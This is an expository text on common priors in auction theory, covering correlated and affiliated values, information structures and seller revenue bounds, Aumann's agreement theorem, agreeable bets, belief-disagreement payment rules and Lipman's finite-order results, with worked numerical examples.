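Harsanyi's original theory already allowed consistent beliefs to differ between players. His example is two firms competing on price, neither of which knows exactly what the other's costs and finances are, or how much the other knows about its own. He replaced this situation with a game that begins with four chance moves. Moves e₁ and e₂ determine each firm's costs and finances, and so its payoffs. Moves f₁ and f₂ determine how much each firm learns about the other. Firm 1 sees the outcomes of e₁ and f₁, and firm 2 sees those of e₂ and f₂. Both know the joint probability distribution of all four moves, which is the common prior. A firm's type is the pair of outcomes it sees.

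In the auction, bidder 1's f-move is learning that bidder 3 is strong or weak, but bidder 1 may also learn nothing. Suppose a report on bidder 3 reaches bidder 1 with probability 0.5, independently of bidder 3's strength or value. Bidder 1 then has three types, with beliefs of 0.8 after hearing "strong", 0.2 after hearing "weak" and 0.5 after hearing nothing. Bidder 3, with a high value, thinks that bidder 1 has heard "strong" with probability 0.4, "weak" with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.5. Bidder 1 bids 1/2 unless the report was "weak", so bidder 3 expects a bid of 1/2 with probability 0.9. This calculation accounts for bidder 3's uncertainty about how much bidder 1 knows, without a regress of guesses about guesses.

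The f-moves also show how a disagreement based on information can look like one based on opinion. Suppose a modeller describes the bidders by their values alone and asks them about bidder 3 on a day when bidder 1 has heard "strong". Bidder 1 answers 0.8 and bidder 2 answers 0.5. Because neither belief depends on the bidder's own value, the modeller concludes that there is no common prior. The inconsistency is spurious, like the one the rumour caused in the two-by-two auction, and it disappears once bidder 1's type includes the report.

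Adding the report commits the modeller to a claim about what bidder 1 would have believed on other days. Bidder 1's beliefs have to average 0.5, so a belief of 0.8 on some days requires beliefs below 0.5 on others. If bidder 1 believes 0.8 a fraction π of the time, the remaining beliefs must average (0.5 − 0.8π)/(1 − π). This can't be negative, so π is at most 0.625. If bidder 1 gave bidder 3 a probability of 0.8 in nine sales out of ten, no version of the model with an average of 0.5 would fit. The modeller would have to choose a different prior, which bidder 2 would also have to share, or accept that the two bidders differ in opinion.

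In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi advises analysts to try a consistent model first, unless they have special reasons not to. The possibility of a missing report supports this advice, because a modeller rarely knows everything the bidders have seen. But it also makes a consistent model easy to defend after the fact, since the modeller can always suppose there was a report, whether or not there was one in the actual sale.

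### Correlated values

Consistent beliefs can also differ when bidders observe only their own values. Suppose the market is hot or cold with probability 1/2 each, and nobody observes which. Each bidder's value is either 0.9 or 0.8. It is 0.9 with probability 0.8 in a hot market and 0.2 in a cold one, independently across bidders given the market. A bidder with a value of 0.9 thinks the market is hot with probability 0.8, and so thinks a rival's value is 0.9 with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A bidder with a value of 0.8 puts that probability at 0.32. If bidder 1's value is 0.9 and bidder 2's is 0.8, they disagree about bidder 3 only because their own values differ.

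In a two-bidder auction with correlated values and possible bids of 0 and 1/2, it is an equilibrium to bid 1/2 with a value of 0.9 and 0 with a value of 0.8. A bidder with a value of 0.8 does better by bidding 1/2 only if the probability that the rival bids 1/2 is above 0.4, and believes that probability is 0.32. For a bidder with a value of 0.9, the threshold is 0.2 and the believed probability is 0.68. If the values were independent and each was 0.9 with probability 1/2, a bidder with a value of 0.8 would expect a rival bid of 1/2 with probability 0.5 and would switch to 1/2, so these strategies would no longer be an equilibrium. When values are correlated, a value of 0.8 suggests a cold market and weak competition, so the bidder can bid low.

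Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*, pointed out that the earlier proposal of subjective but consistent priors amounts to correlated values. They described the original paper, which three of them co-wrote, as "seemingly unaware" of the connection. By definition, if one joint distribution P over all the values generates each bidder's beliefs given that bidder's own value, then the values come from P. Conversely, any joint distribution of values gives each bidder a conditional belief, and those beliefs are consistent. Harsanyi's imagined lottery already allowed for correlation. Economists have written far more about auctions with correlated values than about auctions with subjective priors, so the observation connects the proposal to a large existing literature.

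This settles the proposal as originally defined, with types that are simply values. In the strong-or-weak example, the values are independent and only the types are correlated. In the hot-or-cold market, which treats all bidders alike, two bidders with the same value must have the same belief about a third. Bidders 1 and 2 in the earlier example both have a value of 0.8 and still disagree, because only one of them has seen the report. If bidders with equal values disagree, either the prior treats them differently, perhaps because one of them is in the same trade as the rival, or their types contain more than their values.

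### Affiliation

Economists who study correlated values usually assume affiliation, a form of positive correlation that Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber introduced to auction theory in 1982. Roughly, when one bidder's value is higher, higher values for the others become more likely. The precise definition starts with any two lists of values, with one entry per bidder. A third list takes the higher value in each position, and a fourth takes the lower. The values are affiliated if the product of the probabilities (or densities) of the third and fourth lists is always at least as large as the product for the first two.

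For two bidders with two possible values each, affiliation is a condition on the odds ratio from the odds test. Suppose the table has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, with low values first. If the original lists are low-high and high-low, with probabilities b and c, the new ones are high-high and low-low, with probabilities d and a. Affiliation therefore requires ad ≥ bc, or ad/bc ≥ 1. Both bidders' odds ratios equal ad/bc if their beliefs are consistent, so affiliation requires both ratios to be at least 1, and independence requires them to be exactly 1. The ratio is 6 for the consistent table in the two-by-two auction and (0.34 × 0.34)/(0.16 × 0.16), or about 4.5, for the hot-or-cold market.

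Affiliation matters because it makes first-price auctions tractable. Take two bidders in symmetric positions with values on a continuous scale. Let F(z | x) be the probability that the rival's value is at most z, in the eyes of a bidder with value x, and let f(z | x) be its density. If the rival follows an increasing bidding rule β, then a bid of β(z) wins with probability F(z | x) and gains (x − β(z)) × F(z | x) on average. In equilibrium z = x has to be the best choice, and setting the rate of change to zero there gives

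β′(x) = (x − β(x)) × f(x | x) / F(x | x).

This is the same trade-off between winning more often and paying more as in any first-price auction, but the bidder's belief now depends on x. Affiliation guarantees that f(z | x)/F(z | x) never falls as x rises, so bidders with higher values have at least as much reason to raise their bids. An increasing rule that solves the equation is then an equilibrium. Milgrom and Weber found the solution for any number of symmetric bidders. In the 2025 paper, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that increasing equilibria also exist when values and bids are discrete, if bidders may randomize.

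Suppose the two bidders' values, t₁ and t₂, are each uniform on [0,1] and have the joint density 1 + k(2t₁ − 1)(2t₂ − 1). When k is 0, the values are independent and everyone bids half their value. When k is 1, solving the equation numerically shows that a bidder with value 0.8 bids about 0.43 instead of 0.40, and one with value 0.3 bids about 0.144 instead of 0.15. A bidder with a high value expects a strong rival and bids more, while a bidder with a low value expects a weak one and bids a little less. The calculation requires the bidders to agree on k, since otherwise they have no common prior.

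### What bidders could know, and what the seller earns

A seller may have a good idea of how values vary but not of what the bidders know about each other. For this case, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2017), in *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, fix the distribution of values, allow the bidders any information, and work out which winning bids can arise in equilibrium. The bidders have a common prior, so their beliefs are consistent, but the prior must also match the true distribution of values, which consistency does not require. For example, two bidders who share the mistaken belief that nearly all values are below 0.01 have consistent beliefs, and the seller may earn almost nothing.

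In *Information in the first price auction*, an early draft, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015) consider two bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0,1]. If each knows only their own value, they bid half of it, and the seller earns 1/3 on average. If both know both values, the higher-value bidder pays the lower value, which is also 1/3 on average. In some of the cases in between, the seller's average revenue differs from 1/3.

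Suppose the bidder with the higher value knows that it is higher. This bidder also learns the rival's value if it is at least 40% of their own, and otherwise learns only that it is below 40%. The rival bids their full value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 and a rival at 0.1 then knows only that the rival's bid is between 0 and 0.32. A bid of b in that range wins with probability b/0.32. The expected gain, (0.8 − b) × b/0.32, would keep growing until b reached 0.4, so the best bid is 0.32. With full information, the bidder would have paid 0.1. The seller's average revenue rises from 1/3 to about 0.39.

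The seller's revenue is limited as long as bidders never bid more than the item is worth to them. By the reasoning that gave 0.16 for a value of 0.8, a bidder with value v can secure an average gain of at least v²/4 by bidding v/2. Averaged over all values, each bidder gains at least 1/12, and the two together gain at least 1/6. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so the seller can earn at most 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 on average.

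Bergemann and colleagues construct information that reaches this ceiling. A bidder with a value of 0.8 might receive a signal and conclude that the rival's value is exactly 0.6 with probability 1/4, and otherwise uniform between 0 and 0.6. A bid of 0.6 is then sure to win and gains 0.2. A bid of 0.4 wins half the time and gains 0.4 when it does, so its expected gain is also 0.2. Any bid in between has a lower expected gain. The bidder can do no better than bid 0.6, and gains no more from the signal than from having no information about the rival. The signals vary from sale to sale, and the bidder's beliefs about the rival's value average to the uniform distribution, as a common prior requires.

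Information can also push revenue below 1/3. When a bidder is unsure whether a given bid will win, bidding low can make sense for both the winner and the loser. With private values, Bergemann and colleagues find the exact minimum revenue only for the case where each value is either high or low. They also show that, for some distributions of values, revenue can be many times what it would be if everyone knew all the values, and for others only a tiny fraction of it.

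If the bidders needn't know their own values, the range of expected revenue is wider. The maximum for the two uniform values is the full 2/3. Applying the general formula in Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's short introduction to *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* gives a minimum of 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096.

Bergemann and colleagues explain the seller's minimum revenue with an item that is worth the same amount v to both bidders, uniform on [0,1]. If the bidders have the same information, they compete away all their profit and the seller earns 1/2 on average. If one knows v and the other knows nothing, the informed bidder bids v/2 and the other bids randomly between 0 and 1/2, which leaves the seller with 1/3. In a third case, each bidder receives a signal that is at most x with probability √x, independently of the other's, and v equals the higher of the two signals.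 Each bids a third of their signal, so the winning bid is v/3 and the seller earns 1/6.

No information can lower revenue any further. Suppose the winning bid is cv, with each bidder equally likely to win. A bidder could replace every bid below cw with a bid of exactly cw, for some w. They would then win every time v is below w, instead of half the time, but would always pay cw. This must not be profitable, so

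∫₀ʷ (v − cw) dv ≤ ½ ∫₀ʷ (v − cv) dv,

which simplifies to ½ − c ≤ ¼ − ¼c, or c ≥ 1/3. If winning bids were any lower, raising low bids would pay. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this holds for any pattern of winning bids, not just proportional ones. At the minimum, bidders are indifferent between their own bid and every higher bid.

The extreme cases are artificial, and the 2015 draft acknowledges that the information behind them is unlikely to arise in practice. The bounds are more useful for showing how much revenue in the first-price auction depends on what bidders know about each other. With private values, the second-price auction earns 1/3 in the uniform example whatever the bidders know, if they bid their values. The first-price auction can earn less than 1/3 or up to 1/2, depending on what they know. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2019) show in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence* that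 first-price, second-price and English auctions (where the price rises until one bidder is left) have the same minimum revenue if values are affiliated, bidders are symmetric, and only equilibria where higher signals lead to higher bids are considered. Under these assumptions, the worst case gives the seller no reason to prefer one of these auctions over another.

An economist can also use the lower bound to detect bidders whose beliefs don't fit the model. If two bidders' values are independent and uniform on [0,1], the model implies that the winning bid averages at least 0.096, whatever the bidders know. An average of 0.05 over many sales would mean that the bidders weren't in equilibrium or that their beliefs didn't come from a common prior with the true distribution of values. The economist couldn't tell which from the average alone, and a shared but mistaken prior would be as likely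 an explanation as differences of opinion.

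## Known disagreement and bets between bidders

How bidders react to learning their rivals' beliefs can show whether they disagree because of information or because of opinion, which a seller's average revenue does not show. A bidder should move towards a rival's belief if she thinks the rival has seen something useful, but she has no reason to move if she thinks the belief is only opinion. A common prior therefore limits how much bidders can disagree when they know each other's beliefs, and it rules out certain bets between them.

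### The agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

The proof uses only averages. The model has a list of possible states, one of which is the true state. Each person's information sorts the states into groups, and the person knows which group contains the true state but not which state in that group it is. Let F be a set of states made up of whole groups for both people. If the true state is in F, both people know that it is, both know that both know, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when it is true in every state of some such F that contains the true state.

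Suppose it is common knowledge that the first person gives the event probability a and the second gives it probability b. Then the first person's probability is a in every one of their groups inside F. The probability of the event given F is an average over those groups, so it is also a. By the same argument for the second person's groups, it is also b. Since both people started from the same prior, a = b.

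Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in a survey also called *Agreeing to Disagree*, show how people can reach this point by talking. Two scientists agree that exactly one of seven laws is true, and give laws 1 to 7 the weights 4, 2, 8, 5, 7, 2 and 4 out of 32. Both therefore start with a probability of 24/32, or 0.75, for a claim that holds under laws 1, 3, 4 and 5. The first scientist's experiment shows which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7} contains the true law. The second's shows whether it is in {1, 2, 4} or {3, 5, 6, 7}.

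Suppose the true law is 6. The first scientist now gives the claim probability 12/14 and the second gives it 15/21. They tell each other these numbers and nothing else. The second scientist then rules out law 7, under which the first would have reported 0, and moves to 15/17. The first rules out law 4, under which the second would have reported 9/11, and moves to 7/9. They exchange numbers again. The second scientist hears 7/9 and rules out law 3, under which the first would by now be certain of the claim. The second then also moves to 7/9, and further announcements change nothing.

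Neither agreement nor consistency guarantees accuracy. The claim is false under law 6, so the scientists moved away from the truth when they went from 0.75 to agreeing on 0.78.

With finitely many states, two people who keep announcing their probabilities always eventually agree. Bonanno and Nehring also report a result by McKelvey and Page about averages, which are closer to what a market reveals. If people share a prior and the average of their probabilities is common knowledge, all their probabilities must be equal, even if nobody has announced their own. But when more than two bidders pass on their opinions privately, in pairs, they may never agree, even with a common prior.

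The theorem also permits some disagreement that is common knowledge. In the earlier example with a strong or weak bidder 3, bidder 2 always gives bidder 3 a 0.5 chance of having a high value. Bidder 1, who knows whether bidder 3 is strong, puts the chance at 0.8 if so and 0.2 if not. Since bidder 1's belief is never 0.5, it is common knowledge that the two disagree. But the direction of their disagreement isn't common knowledge, and the theorem applies only when the probabilities themselves are.

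### Myerson's two coaches

In Myerson's example of a difference of opinion, it is common knowledge that each of two coaches gives their own team a 2/3 chance of winning. The beliefs themselves can easily come from a common prior. Suppose both coaches start at 1/2, and each gets a private signal that names the winner correctly with probability 2/3, with the two signals independent given the winner. A coach whose signal names their own team then gives that team a 2/3 chance.

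Both coaches may receive signals that favour their own teams. If team A is going to win, this happens when coach A's signal is correct and coach B's is wrong, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If team B is going to win, the probability is also 2/9. So in two matches out of nine, each coach gives their own team a 2/3 chance of winning, and neither has a biased opinion.

If the coaches share a common prior, they cannot still disagree once they know each other's estimates. Coach A, having seen a signal for team A, thinks coach B's signal favours team B with probability 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so coach A thinks coach B will probably agree that team A is the favourite. If coach B then announces a 2/3 chance for team B, coach A learns that the signals conflict. One signal for each team is equally likely whichever team wins, so coach A goes back to 1/2. Coach B does the same on hearing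 coach A's estimate.

If two coaches hear each other's estimates and both stay at 2/3, each must be discounting the other's opinion. Each might think the other's signal is worthless, or that the other has no signal and is just loyal. But if they shared a prior that included how reliable each coach's signal is, they would agree on how much weight to give each other's estimates, and by Aumann's argument they could not knowingly disagree. The same reasoning applies to bidders who have discussed a rival at length and still openly disagree.

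### Bets that favour everybody

The agreement theorem gives a necessary condition for a common prior. Bets give a condition that is also sufficient.

A bet between two bidders specifies a payment from one to the other for every type profile. The bet is agreeable if every type of both bidders expects to profit from it, in which case it is common knowledge that both expect to profit. Hellman and Pintér, in *Charges and Bets*, credit Yossi Feinberg with the general result that, in every finite model, an agreeable bet exists exactly when there is no common prior.

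To prove one direction, suppose the bidders have a common prior P. Averaging bidder 1's expected gains over bidder 1's types, weighted by P, gives bidder 1's overall expected gain under P. Bidder 2's overall expected gain is the same number with the opposite sign. The two can't both be positive, so at least one type of one bidder doesn't expect to profit.

The other direction, that an agreeable bet exists when there is no common prior, has a geometric proof. For each bidder, consider the set of all distributions over type profiles that would produce that bidder's beliefs. Each set has many members, because the bidder's own types can have any weights. If there is no common prior, the two sets don't overlap. Each set is also convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is a member, so a flat boundary separates the sets, as a straight line separates two discs that don't touch. The boundary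 is defined by one number for each type profile, and these numbers, after adding a constant if necessary, are the payments in an agreeable bet.

The altered two-by-two auction from earlier has no common prior, so it must have such a bet. A low bidder 1 thinks bidder 2 is low with probability 0.8, and a high bidder 1 with probability 0.4. A low bidder 2 thinks bidder 1 is low with probability 1/2, and a high bidder 2 with probability 1/4. These payments from bidder 2 to bidder 1 will do, with a minus sign meaning that bidder 1 pays:

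| | Bidder 2 low | Bidder 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1 low** | 20 | −70 |
| **Bidder 1 high** | −25 | 20 |

A low bidder 1 expects to gain 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 70 = 2 from the bet, and a high bidder 1 expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 25 = 2. Both types of bidder 2 expect to gain 2.5. In the original auction, a low bidder 2 thinks bidder 1 is low with probability 2/3, so this type would expect to lose 5 and would refuse the bet.

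Bets also show how serious an inconsistency is. When the odds test failed because somebody rounded 2/3 to 0.66, a bet that all four types like still exists. But the four types' average gain, using the weights in the original table, is at most 0.4% of the largest payment. No bet can offer all four types more than that, so a tiny betting fee would put them off. Hellman and Pintér turn this into a scale by defining what it means for beliefs to be within some distance of having a common prior. They prove that beliefs are within that distance exactly when no bet offers every type an expected gain above the matching fraction of that bidder's largest payment.

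(The equivalence can fail with infinitely many states. Feinberg found a model with neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet. Hellman and Pintér restore the equivalence by admitting looser priors, whose probabilities need only add up over finitely many events at a time.)

Hellman and Pintér point out that none of this depends on how the bidders got their beliefs. Two bidders may have started with different priors and still hold beliefs now that a single prior could have produced, and in the theory those beliefs are consistent. The bets they would accept depend only on their current beliefs, not on whether they ever shared a prior.

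### Side bets as a source of revenue

Suppose bidder 1 thinks bidder 3 has a high value with probability 0.7, bidder 2 thinks the probability is 0.3, and these beliefs are common knowledge. They agree to a bet in which bidder 2 pays bidder 1 100 if bidder 3's value is high, and bidder 1 pays bidder 2 100 if it is low. Bidder 1 expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. Bidder 2 also expects to gain 40, because he thinks the value is low with probability 0.7.

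Each bidder expects to gain 40 from a bet of 100, so a seller could charge each of them 39 to arrange it and collect 78 with no risk. With a bet of 1,000 the seller would collect 780, and revenue grows without limit as the bet gets larger. No selling procedure therefore earns the most from these two bidders, and the item for sale hardly matters. The 80 that the bidders think they gain in total doesn't exist, since the bet only moves money between them. If the true probability is 1/2, each of them breaks even on the bet on average and loses the fee.

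If the seller and bidders share a common prior, the seller can't expect to earn more than the item's expected value to whoever gets it. Everybody's expected gains, including the seller's, add up to that value, and bidders take part only if they don't expect to lose. Bets can still help a seller reach this limit when values are correlated, because bidders with different values then hold different beliefs about their rivals and so prefer different bets. Crémer and McLean proved in 1988 that a seller can sometimes take the bidders' entire surplus in this way.

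The informed and uninformed bidders from the earlier example can't bet like this. Suppose bidder 1 knows that bidder 3 is strong, and so gives a high value a probability of 0.8. Bidder 1 offers a bet in which bidder 2 pays 100 if bidder 3's value is high and receives 120 if it is low. With a probability of 0.5, bidder 2 expects to gain 10, while bidder 1 expects to gain 56. But if bidder 3 were weak, bidder 1 would expect to lose 76 and would not offer the bet. Bidder 2 can therefore infer from the offer that bidder 3 is strong. Bidder 2 then raises the probability to 0.8, expects to lose 56, and turns the bet down. In the case of 0.7 and 0.3, bidder 2 learns nothing from the offer, because each bidder already knew what the other believed.

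These calculations assume that the bidders have unlimited money and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average gains. If money is limited, the stakes can't exceed what the poorer bidder can pay. Risk aversion also limits them. For example, a bidder with 1,000 and logarithmic utility of wealth, who sees a 0.7 probability of winning at even odds, stakes 400 and would pay at most about 79 for the opportunity to bet. Inconsistent beliefs still produce bets that everybody likes, because risk aversion matters little when the stakes are small enough.

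Risk aversion also gives people with a common prior a reason to trade. A dealer who needs the item might pay someone for a promise of compensation if a strong rival turns up, and both could be better off without disagreeing about anything. The usual no-trade theorems, as Bonanno and Nehring describe them, assume that the traders have already shared their risks efficiently. A side bet between two bidders therefore doesn't prove that they differ in opinion.

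The two bidders also couldn't settle a bet on bidder 3's value, because nobody ever announces it. They would have to bet on something visible, such as bidder 3's bid, and bidder 3 might then change the bid, especially if one of them offered a share of the winnings.

### A payment rule with a built-in bet

In *Payment Design under Belief Disagreement*, Lu and Zhang (2026) study a seller who builds the bet into the auction. The buyers' values are independent, and the seller knows their true distribution. A buyer's belief about rivals' values depends on the buyer's own value and may be wrong. Buyers do correctly predict how a rival with any given value will behave. No buyer has to pay more than the value they reported, which keeps the stakes finite.

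In the paper's leading case, buyers overestimate how similar other buyers' tastes are to their own. If a fraction q of buyers are of some type, a buyer of that type thinks the fraction is q + α(1 − q), where α measures the strength of the bias. Suppose a specialist values the item at 30 and a generalist at 12, and one buyer in five is a specialist. With α = 0.5, a specialist thinks the rival is a specialist with probability 0.6 instead of the true 0.2.

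The seller asks each of two buyers for their type and sells to the higher one, tossing a coin if they match. A generalist who wins pays 12. A specialist who wins pays the full 30 against a generalist but only 18 against another specialist. Lu and Zhang write that this discount "reads as a bet". A specialist thinks the other buyer is a specialist with probability 0.6, so a truthful specialist expects to gain 0.6 × ½ × 12 = 3.6. A specialist who pretends to be a generalist wins half the time against a generalist and saves 18, so the expected gain is the same, 0.4 × ½ × 18 = 3.6. The seller earns 18.00 on average, against 15.60 from the best such rule if the buyers' beliefs were accurate. The item is worth 18.48 on average to the buyer who gets it. A specialist with accurate beliefs would claim to be a generalist, because the discount is rare.

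With two buyers, these beliefs are consistent, because they follow from a common prior in which both are specialists with probability 0.12, both are generalists with probability 0.72, and each mixed case has probability 0.08. The true probabilities are 0.04, 0.64, and 0.16 for each mixed case. So the two buyers share a mistaken prior, and their difference of opinion is with the seller.

With three buyers, there is no common prior, because Lu and Zhang's buyers treat their rivals' types as independent of each other. The prior probability that buyers 1 and 2 are specialists and buyer 3 is a generalist would be 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.048 under buyer 1's beliefs and 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 under buyer 3's.

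The direction of the mistake matters as well as its size. If there are two types and each overestimates how common the other is, Lu and Zhang show that the seller gains nothing from the buyers' mistakes under the same allocation, however large they are. A discount looks worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller in the same state where lying looks most attractive, and the two effects cancel.

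Lu and Zhang fitted a distribution of values to eBay records of 1,000 auctions of proof coin sets from 2007 and 2008. They then simulated four buyers who each report which of ten price bands their value is in. The winner pays the bottom of their band, with a discount if all four buyers are in the same band. With α = 0.5, the seller earns $20.91 per item, compared with $16.84 in a second-price auction and $16.54 under the same bands with accurate beliefs. The largest discount is $11.17. All four buyers are in the same band in one sale in a thousand, but each buyer believes the probability that all three rivals are in their band is about 0.17.

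The rule's advantage depends on the numbers of bands and buyers. With two bands, it earns $3.80 less than the second-price auction, and with ten bands it falls behind once there are twelve buyers. A first-price auction also earns more when buyers have this bias, because buyers who expect rivals' values to be close to their own shade their bids less. Lu and Zhang compare banded rules with the first-price auction under a smoother version of the bias, where buyers expect rivals' values to cluster near their own. With a strong bias, the first-price auction earns between $21.05 and $21.19. Truthful rules without subsidies earn at most $20.82 with ten equally likely bands, but a rule with ten bands of equal width in dollars, whose payments depend on how many rivals are in each band, earns $21.59. With weaker biases, Lu and Zhang's bounds are too loose to rank the two formats.

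The coin records supply the price scale but no information about beliefs. Lu and Zhang's statistical test rejects the fitted distribution of values, and they present the dollar figures as scenarios. The comparison still shows that a seller can profit from buyers' inconsistent beliefs without exotic side bets, because a first-price auction already captures some of that profit.

### Selling data to a rival

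In *A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025), players also solve incompatible versions of one game. At least three players each pay 1 to guess the next toss of a coin that may be biased, and those who guess right share the pot. Everybody sees a public record of past tosses. Player 1 also has a longer private record and can sell part of it to player 2. The other players are wrongly certain that nobody has data beyond the public record.

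The players disagree about who knows what, not about the coin itself. They all start by regarding every bias as equally likely, so a player who has seen H heads in R tosses gives heads a probability of (1 + H)/(2 + R). One head in two tosses gives 0.5, and 69 heads in 98 tosses gives 0.7. Casaburi and colleagues let each player compute an equilibrium of the game as that player sees it and then play their own part in it. The resulting bets may not be an equilibrium of any single game.

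The lowest price player 1 can accept for the data is the profit player 1 expects to lose by making player 2 a better-informed competitor. The highest price player 2 can pay is the expected profit gained, which Casaburi and colleagues calculate using player 1's estimate of the coin. Suppose the estimated chance of heads is 0.5 based on the public record and 0.4 based on player 1's record, and the part for sale would lower player 2's estimate to 0.25. A sale is then possible only if there are at least twelve players. In a smaller game, there are too few uninformed players to exploit, and the two informed players mostly take money from each other.

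In other cases, player 1 would give the data away. If the data lead player 2 to bet on tails while player 1 bets on heads, the two never have to split a pot, and both do better at the others' expense. For some combinations of beliefs, however, the competition after a sale leaves player 1 expecting to lose money, while the least-informed players profit.

The uninformed players think they are in a symmetric game with an average gain of zero, and they are content to play. If they shared a prior with player 1, they would allow for the chance that someone has a longer record and hesitate to join a game in which all winnings come from other players.

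### Can anyone tell information from opinion?

Suppose an economist can ask the coaches anything about their beliefs. Each coach says that their own team has a 2/3 chance of winning, and each knows that the other says this. A common prior can still produce these answers.

Barton Lipman, an economist, found a way to construct such a prior. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, starts from a pure difference of opinion in which one player gives an event 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3, just like the coaches. The construction makes several copies of each outcome and hands out information that mixes them up. With four copies of each outcome there are eight equally likely states, and each coach gets message 1, 2 or 3:

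| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winner** | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| **Coach A's message** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Coach B's message** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A coach who gets message 1 or 2 gives their own team a 2/3 chance of winning, and a coach who gets message 3 knows that their team will lose. Suppose both get message 1. Coach A thinks the state is 1, 2 or 5, so coach B must have message 1 or 2 and favour team B. Coach B can work out in the same way that coach A favours team A. Each coach therefore knows that the other disagrees, even though they have a common prior.

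But the coaches' beliefs aren't common knowledge. Coach A thinks the state might be 2, where coach B has message 2 and thinks that coach A probably has message 3. So coach A doesn't know that coach B knows what coach A believes. An economist who also asks about beliefs about beliefs about beliefs will find the difference. With more copies, the difference appears only at higher levels. It takes 2,048 states to match the original beliefs through ten levels, and the match always fails at some level.

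Lipman proves that this works in general. A first-order belief is about the facts, a second-order belief is about another player's first-order belief, and so on. For any finite model, any state in it and any finite number N, there is another finite model, with a common prior, and a state of that model where all the players' beliefs match the original ones up to order N. The only condition is weak consistency, which means it is common knowledge that no player gives positive probability to an event being true while some player gives it probability zero. If weak consistency fails, no common prior can match the beliefs at every finite order.

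The altered two-by-two auction satisfies the condition, because every type gives positive probability to both rival types. The bidders who openly hold 0.7 and 0.3 also satisfy it, so their disagreement looks like a difference of information to anyone who checks only finitely many levels of belief. In an early draft of *Approximately Common Priors* (1995), Lipman concluded that the line between differences of information and differences of opinion is "more blurred than one might suppose". The uninformed players in the data-selling game fail the condition, since they give probability zero to something player 1 knows to be true, and a few questions about their beliefs would show that they disagree about more than information.

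This is compatible with the earlier result that consistent beliefs are rare, filling no region in the space of possible beliefs. Hellman and Samet fix the list of types and vary the probabilities, whereas Lipman can add as many types as necessary. With enough types, every pattern of beliefs has a consistent one arbitrarily close to it, if close means similar at low orders of belief.

Lipman warns that similar beliefs at low orders don't imply similar behaviour. For example, if the coaches' opinions are common knowledge, each expects to gain a third of the stake from an even bet on their own team, whatever the stake. In the eight-state version, suppose a coach with message 2 accepts. The other coach might know the result and refuse, so the bet goes ahead only in the state where the coach with message 2 loses. That coach should therefore refuse. A coach with message 1 then knows that the bet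 goes ahead only if the other coach also has message 1. That leaves states 1 and 5, one of which each team wins, so the expected gain is zero and even the smallest fee would stop the bet.

Offering a bet can therefore help show whether beliefs differ because of information or opinion when a questionnaire can't. If two coaches accept a bet, each see that the other has accepted, and still want to double the stake, their disagreement is hard to explain with private signals, unless they are sharing a risk or enjoy gambling.

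Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir laid the mathematical foundations for such models in 1985. Lipman recounts that they showed that a player's beliefs at all orders together determine whether a common prior exists, so players can check for one without knowing how the beliefs came about. In the altered auction, all four beliefs are common knowledge, so either bidder can calculate the odds ratios of 6 and 3 without knowing the rival's value, and conclude that the bidders differ in opinion.

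The check uses infinitely many orders of belief, so it does not conflict with Lipman's theorem. Bidders in a model know all of these orders because the modeller assumes that the whole table of beliefs is common knowledge. Real bidders could not learn them all through a finite conversation.

Even a player who has a belief at every order can be wrong about whether a common prior exists, because the check covers only what that player thinks possible. In the data-selling game, the uninformed players believe that everybody has the same record and the same estimate, and that everybody knows this. They therefore conclude that a common prior exists, but player 1, who knows about the longer record, can tell that it doesn't.

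## Arguments for and against assuming a common prior

Economists usually write down a common prior and derive bidders' beliefs from it, rather than starting from the beliefs and testing whether one prior could have produced them. Aumann (1987) pointed out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that anyone who writes "let p be the probability" of something, instead of giving each player a separate p, has assumed a common prior. He counted auctions among the many fields that routinely do this. He also admitted that the assumption was the one part of his model that didn't follow from Bayesian decision theory.

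The common prior assumption is usually called the Harsanyi doctrine. The argument for it is that rational people with the same information should hold the same beliefs, so rational bidders who disagree must have different information. A model should therefore give all bidders the same prior and let their beliefs differ only because of what they observe. Real bidders may not be fully rational, so one can accept the premise and still reject the conclusion. One can also assume a common prior for convenience, without accepting the premise.

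### Should the same information produce the same beliefs?

In the standard theory of subjective probability, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, a person's choices determine both their utilities and their probabilities. Economists let utilities differ from person to person, and Aumann defended treating probabilities differently. He argued that utilities express tastes, which can't be judged as biased or unbiased, whereas probabilities can, and we criticize people whose hopes colour their judgment. We also consult experts about probabilities but not about tastes. For example, a collector can ask a consultant how likely a rival is to pay 0.7 for a painting, but it would make no sense to ask how much to like it. Aumann concluded that people who "have always been fed precisely the same information" have no rational basis for holding different probabilities.

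This shows that some probability estimates are better than others, but not that each body of evidence has exactly one best estimate. Two careful consultants with the same file might still estimate 0.5 and 0.6. The doctrine still needs something that determines a single prior.

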